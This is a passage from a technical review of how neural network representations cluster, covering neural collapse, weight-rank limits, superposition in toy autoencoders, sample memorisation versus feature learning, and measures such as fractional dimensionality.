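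The procedure uses the knowledge that each merged class contains two original ones, and it matches groups to original classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. This outside help can't explain 93% accuracy, because there are only two ways to match each pair. But a linear classifier can reach high accuracy even when the differences between groups are small, as long as they are consistent, so this result is compatible with a low NC1.

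The amount of structure depended on how different the merged classes were. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which combine similar classes, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, while buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them. Classes separated more clearly in random groups of the same size. Yang and colleagues also split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The representations first formed ten clusters and later 20, but the two halves of an original class stayed closer to each other than to other classes.

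The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

Yang and colleagues also prove a version for a two-layer network trained on four Gaussian clusters with two labels. After a limited number of steps, samples from the same cluster have much more similar representations than samples from different clusters with the same label. The theorem requires n to be far below the cube root of d, which means far fewer than 100 samples for a million input dimensions. It therefore doesn't explain the image experiments, which had 16 samples per dimension. Neither result shows how the structure changes with n/d.

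### Clusters of samples and the rank of the weights

Clustered samples also limit the rank of the weight matrices when training uses weight decay. *Neural Rank Collapse* derives this from the condition that holds when training stops. The push from the errors then balances the decay, so for a layer with weight matrix W and decay coefficient ρ,

ρW = (1/n) Σₖ δₖ hₖᵀ.

The vector hₖ is the layer's input for sample k, and δₖ is the error signal at the layer's outputs for that sample. Each term in the sum is a column times a row, so it has rank one. If the samples form q groups, each with identical hₖ and labels, the terms within a group are the same. The sum then has at most q different terms, so W has rank at most q.

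Real groups have some scatter, so W lies within a bounded distance of a matrix of rank q. The bound shrinks with less scatter within the groups or more weight decay, and it also depends on how smoothly the loss varies within each group. The rank limit depends on the number of groups, not on n, so adding samples to existing groups doesn't change it.

The rank limit applies to every layer if the raw inputs are clustered, but only to later layers if the clusters first form in a hidden layer. In a two-layer network, neural collapse therefore limits the rank of the output weights but not of the first-layer weight matrix, whose rows are the hidden neurons' weight vectors.

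In one experiment, a four-layer network with tanh neurons learned to reproduce inputs drawn from several Gaussian clusters. The rank of its weight matrices fell from high to near the number of clusters as the scatter fell or the weight decay increased. In another experiment, on MNIST, the small singular values of each layer shrank during training, and shrank more with stronger weight decay. The scatter within digit classes fell over the same period, which is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment didn't vary the scatter separately to test its effect.

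### More classes than a simplex can hold

A simplex with one corner for each of C classes needs C − 1 dimensions, so it fits in a hidden layer of width m only if C is at most m + 1. Language models far exceed this limit because every token they can predict is a class. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) work out what replaces the simplex when C is between m + 2 and 2m.

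They again treat representations as free variables, and they fix the length of every representation and every class's output weight vector at one. The loss divides the network's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. As the temperature goes to zero, the best arrangements are exactly those in which all class vectors are at least 90 degrees apart from each other. For example, the class vectors can be any C of the 2m points on the coordinate axes at distance one from the origin. Every sample's representation still equals the output weight vector of its class.

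Several arrangements can meet the 90-degree condition. With m = 4 and C = 6, one is a tetrahedron in three dimensions and a pair of opposite points in the fourth. Another is two equilateral triangles in planes at right angles to each other. Alcala and colleagues prove that among the arrangements that meet the condition, the first kind has the lower loss at low enough temperatures and the second at high enough ones. Their participation ratios are 3.86 and 4, so principal components would hardly distinguish them, but the cosines would because only the first arrangement contains opposite vectors.

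These arrangements need negative coordinates, which a ReLU layer can't output. When the last hidden layer is a ReLU layer, its class means can be at right angles to each other only if C is at most m. For C above 2m, the exact shapes are known only for m = 2, where the class vectors form a regular polygon. Earlier work showed that the class vectors spread evenly over the sphere when m is fixed and C grows without limit.

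## Embeddings of input features as the dataset grows

The results on neuron directions concern the rows of the first weight matrix W. They don't establish whether its columns, the feature embeddings, also cluster into a few directions as the number of samples grows. Most of the evidence comes from small networks with far more input features than hidden units, where the embeddings can't all be at right angles to each other.

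### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word superposition for a network that stores more features than its hidden layer has dimensions. They studied an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input:

h = Wx and x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

The hidden vector h has m entries, and x and x′ each have d. The maximum applies to each entry separately, and b is a list of constants. The hidden units are linear, and the ReLU applies only to the output. The model uses the same matrix to map the features into the hidden layer and back out.

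Two features can share one hidden unit if their embeddings are 1 and −1. The input (0.7, 0) gives h = 0.7, and the outputs are 0.7 and max(0, −0.7) = 0, which match the input. The input (0, 0.4) also comes back unchanged. But (0.7, 0.4) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0), so the scheme fails when both features are active. If each is active independently with probability p, sharing causes an error with probability p², while dropping one feature causes an error with probability p. At p = 0.001, sharing causes errors a thousand times less often.

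Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on effectively unlimited data with five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in separate dimensions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, four features formed two opposite pairs. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

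### Polygons of samples and polygons of features

Henighan and colleagues limited the number of samples. In their experiment with d = 10,000 and m = 2, each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so about ten features are active in a typical input. They scaled every input to length one and trained the network for 50,000 steps, using the whole dataset at each step.

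A short construction explains why, with few samples, the samples form a polygon while the feature embeddings look scattered. Suppose no two samples share an active feature, and write xₖᵢ for the value of feature i in sample k. Place the hidden vectors h₁, …, hₙ at the corners of a regular polygon of radius R, and give each feature i that is active in sample k the embedding xₖᵢhₖ. When the input is sample j, the output for that feature is

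max(0, xₖᵢ(hₖ·hⱼ) + bᵢ).

The constant bᵢ = −xₖᵢR² cos(360°/n) makes this output zero for every sample other than k. For sample k, the output is exactly xₖᵢ if R² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/n)). Two hidden units can therefore memorise any number of such samples given unlimited numerical precision, as Henighan and colleagues also note. The features of one sample all point toward its corner but have different lengths, and a feature that occurs in two samples would point somewhere between their corners. A plot of the feature embeddings therefore looks messy even though the samples' hidden vectors form a regular polygon.

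The required radius is 1.2 for five samples and 22.5 for a hundred. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors grew longer up to about n = 30 and later became much shorter. Two random inputs share 0.01 active features on average, so a sample overlaps with about one other at n = 100 and about seven at n = 700, which is roughly where the polygons broke down.

From about n = 5,000, the network represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. About 99.5% of inputs contain none of the five, and most of the rest contain exactly one, so the samples' hidden vectors now formed a pentagon too.

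Memorised samples can form a polygon with any number of corners because each sample always has the same feature values, so the constants can cancel the interference exactly. But a feature's value varies from input to input, and a constant large enough to cancel interference from a strongly active neighbour also erases the feature's own weak activations. Each added corner makes this problem worse because it increases the cosine between neighbouring corners, which is 0.31 for a pentagon and 0.5 for a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues also observed that independent features don't form a hexagon.

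Learning the five features barely improves the reconstruction. All features are equally frequent, so the five together account for only 0.05% of the inputs' squared length on average.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied how wide the hidden layer must be for the network to represent every feature. Leaving a feature out adds a fixed amount to the loss that depends on how often the feature is active. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the average number E of active features per input and shrinks as the width m increases. In their narrower networks, some embeddings had substantial lengths and the rest had lengths near zero, even though all features had the same frequency and importance. The width above which every feature gets a substantial embedding grows like E log(d/E). For d = 10,000 and E = 10, this expression is 69, so a layer of two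 units is far too narrow, although the formula is not accurate for such small layers.

Guo and colleagues derive this result by treating the interference as Gaussian noise. Their experiments agree with it, but it isn't a theorem. They drew a new batch of samples at every training step, so the result applies to unlimited data and gives no threshold for n. They list the absence of finite datasets as a limitation.

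Henighan and colleagues' networks did worse on new inputs at sample counts between the two polygon regimes than at smaller or larger n. This is a case of double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as the dataset or the network grows. The average test loss peaked at about 1.01, slightly worse than the loss of 1 for a network that always outputs zero. The peak was larger with longer training, and in networks with m = 4 a strong enough weight decay removed it.

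### Does the switch happen at n = d?

Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment in a comment published with Henighan and colleagues' paper and found the same regimes at different sample counts. His polygons of samples broke down near n = 100 instead of 700, and the features became dominant near n = 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those two points, his test loss reached 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could find the cause of these differences. The switch to features came at half of d in the original experiment and twice d in Jermyn's, so its position is uncertain by a factor of four.

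Jermyn tested two explanations for the dataset size at which the switch happens. One was that weight decay keeps the weights too small to memorise a large dataset. Stronger decay should then make the switch happen at a smaller dataset size, but the switch didn't move. The other was that the network needs several examples of each feature, in different combinations with other features. A feature that occurs in only one sample always appears with the same other features, so nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

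| Samples n | Average appearances per feature | Features that never appear |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | 20 | almost none |

Jermyn tested the second explanation by varying the probability p that a feature is active. When he plotted the results against np, the expected number of times a feature appears, the switch came at an np of about ten for very different values of p. The curves lined up less neatly in networks with more hidden units, and he did not consider the question settled.

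The original setup can't show whether the switch happens when each feature has appeared ten times on average or when n = d, because the two conditions coincide. A feature appears np = (n/d)E times on average, where E is the average number of active features per input. Since E = 10, this equals ten when n = d. Marius Hobbhahn, who also replicated the experiment, used 1,000 features and saw the switch with a tenth as many samples. He also made each feature ten times more frequent, which kept E at 10, so both rules predict his result.

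Distinguishing the two explanations requires varying E. For example, with d = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the switch would occur at n = 1,000 if it depends on each feature appearing ten times, but still at n = 10,000 if it depends on a fixed ratio of n to d. Jermyn's sweep favours the count of appearances, provided he kept d fixed while varying p.

The ratio n/d does appear in another of his experiments, in which he repeated some samples in a large dataset. Every input has length one, so the dataset's total squared length is n, and each feature accounts for about n/d of it. A sample repeated R times accounts for R. Memorising it should therefore reduce the loss more than learning a feature once R exceeds roughly n/d, regardless of p. At n = 30,000, a sample that occurred five times replaced one of the five features. When more than five samples were repeated, the network memorised five of them and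 represented none of the features.

For large n/d, models memorised repeated samples once R reached about 0.4n/d, which is consistent with the argument up to a constant factor. For small n/d, memorisation took more than n/d repeats. Both setups again had ten active features per input, so they don't show that p is irrelevant. If the argument also held for samples that occur only once, it would predict a switch at a fixed n/d, which contradicts the rule of ten appearances.

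At n = 10,000, some of Jermyn's networks briefly learned the features but lost them before training ended, so measuring at an earlier step could have placed the switch at a smaller n.

### Measuring embeddings in two dimensions

Principal component analysis can't detect the switch when m = 2, because vectors spread evenly around a plane have a participation ratio of 2 however many there are. A pentagon of five features, a polygon of a hundred samples and a round cloud of 10,000 embeddings all have a ratio of 2.

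Elhage and colleagues therefore measure what share of a dimension each feature has. Write eᵢ for the embedding of feature i and ûᵢ for its direction. The feature's fractional dimensionality is

dimᵢ = |eᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ûᵢ·eⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has the value 1, and each member of an isolated opposite pair has 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the squared cosines between one corner and all five are 1, 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655. They add up to 2.5, so the value is 1/2.5 = 0.4. In general, each corner of a regular polygon with k corners has the value 2/k.

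Henighan and colleagues applied the same formula to the samples' hidden vectors. With few samples, each sample's value was close to 2/n and the features' values were small. With many samples, five features had large values and everything else had small ones. The five values were clearly below 0.4, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the thousands of tiny embeddings in the denominator. If each of the other 9,995 embeddings were only 1% as long as the main five and pointed in a random direction, the five values would fall to 0.33.

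Fractional dimensionality doesn't detect clustering either, because it ignores the sign of the cosine. It is 1/2 for each of four embeddings at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and also 1/2 for each embedding when two are at (1, 0) and two are at (0, 1). The network can tell all four features apart only in the first arrangement. Distinguishing the two arrangements requires the signed cosines or a plot.

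Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove what follows if the fractional dimensionalities add up to m, the largest possible total. The proof uses another measure, the leverage score, which is the maximum over all directions v of

(v·eᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v·eⱼ)².

Setting v = eᵢ gives the fractional dimensionality, which therefore can't exceed the leverage score. The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. If the fractional dimensionalities also add up to m, each must equal the corresponding leverage score. This happens only if eᵢ is an eigenvector of F = WWᵀ, the matrix that uncentred principal component analysis uses for the embeddings.

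The features then fall into groups that lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each group has the same variance in every direction within its subspace. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and heads and tails are opposite points on the line perpendicular to it. The eigenvalues of F are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so principal components can separate the two groups here, but they can't show that rock, paper and scissors form a triangle.

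The theorem concerns a given weight matrix and makes no assumption about the number of samples. Its condition held closely in 3,200 training runs with d = 1,024, with some deviation when the features were very sparse. Those runs varied width and sparsity but not n. The condition also holds for a round scatter of embeddings in two dimensions, so checking it can't show whether a network has memorised its samples or learned features.

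### Samples with a direction of their own

In trained networks on real data, the true features are usually unknown but the samples are known. Chris Olah, one of the original team, proposed a measure for this case in a comment on the paper by Henighan and colleagues. For a sample with hidden vector hᵢ, it is

D*ᵢ = the maximum over v of (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v·hⱼ)².

This is the leverage score again, with samples in place of features. A value near 1 means that some direction in the hidden layer responds to this sample and hardly to any other. The ordinary fractional dimensionality can miss such a direction if the sample also activates features shared with many other samples.

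Olah computed D* for an MNIST digit classifier with one hidden layer of 512 units. Most training images had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be oddly drawn digits. He suggested that the network might have memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive. The values for all samples sum to at most 512, so the average over MNIST's 60,000 training images is below 0.009. An image with a hundred times that average would share its direction very little with other images.

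Hobbhahn reproduced the shape of this distribution but found that it hardly changed during training. Ranking the images by D* gave nearly the same order in a randomly initialised network as after training. D* therefore seems to measure mostly how unusual an image is, and a high value alone doesn't show that the network memorised it. Changing the weight decay also made little difference, and misclassified training images were spread across the whole range of values. Comparing the trained network with the initial one would show which images gained a direction through training.

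D* assigns a value to each sample, whereas principal components describe the layer as a whole. But D* doesn't reveal clusters directly. Ten samples with the same hidden vector each have a D* of at most 0.1, and so does a sample that only shares its directions with many different neighbours.

### Tokens with the same role

Two features with the same embedding would be impossible to tell apart in an autoencoder, but sharing an embedding can be harmless in a classifier if the features have the same meaning for the label. In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2024) study a task with many such features. Their vocabulary has d = 1,200 words, divided equally among three concepts such as vegetables, dairy and meat. Each class is a fixed sequence of 15 concepts, and each sentence in that class replaces every concept with a random word from it, so exchanging "carrot" for "potato"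 never changes the label.

The network maps each word to an embedding with m = 100 coordinates, places the 15 embeddings side by side and applies a linear classifier. With 1,000 classes, five training sentences per class and equally frequent words, it classified every test sentence correctly. The embeddings gathered at three points, one per concept, that formed an equilateral triangle. A plot of the first two principal components showed nearly all of their variation, since the first two singular values were 34.9 and 34.7 and the third was 0.001.

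Laurent and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimises the expected loss with weight decay, which corresponds to unlimited sentences per class. The proof requires equal word frequencies and a symmetric set of classes. The theorem predicts embeddings of length 1.422, and the trained embeddings averaged 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.13, even though n was only 5,000. The theorem doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches this solution.

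The result changed in a second experiment with unequal word frequencies, where the i-th most common word of each concept had probability proportional to 1/i, roughly as in natural text. Laurent and colleagues also tested a version with layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each embedding to mean zero and a fixed length before the classifier uses it.

| Layer normalisation | Training sentences | Test accuracy | Embeddings of one concept |
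|---|---|---|---|
| No | 500,000 | 100% | same direction, longer for common words |
| No | 5,000 | 45% | same direction, longer for common words |
| Yes | 5,000 | 100% | same direction and length after normalisation |

With layer normalisation, words of the same concept receive the same normalised embedding at the minimum of the expected loss, whatever their frequencies. Laurent and colleagues prove that, without it, a solution with identical embeddings can't have zero gradient if the frequencies differ. They show that another solution exists, in which the directions coincide and the lengths increase with frequency, and they conjecture that it is the best one. So complete collapse in this task requires layer normalisation only when some words are more common than others, and the directions can cluster without it.

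The embeddings already pointed in three directions with 5,000 sentences, so the larger dataset didn't cause that alignment. It did affect the classifier's output weights. With five sentences per class, one position may happen to contain common words with long embeddings and another rare words with short ones, even if both positions hold the same concept. The network then learns output weights of different sizes for the two positions, and these weights fail on new sentences. With 500 sentences per class, the mixture of common and rare words is similar at every position.

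The two datasets contain about 4 and 417 sentences per word in the vocabulary, so the experiments didn't test whether the directions would stop clustering when n is below d. Even in the smaller dataset, the rarest words appeared about ten times each. An experiment with fewer sentences could test how many times a word must appear for its embedding to cluster with others.

Laurent and colleagues observed similar collapse in transformers, including some that predicted the next word, but their proofs cover only the simple network. Even in that network, the rows of W don't necessarily cluster when its columns, the embeddings, do. Without layer normalisation, rotating all embeddings and output weights together changes neither the network's function nor the weight penalty. The 1,200 columns of W can therefore gather in three directions while its 100 rows point in many directions within a single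 plane.
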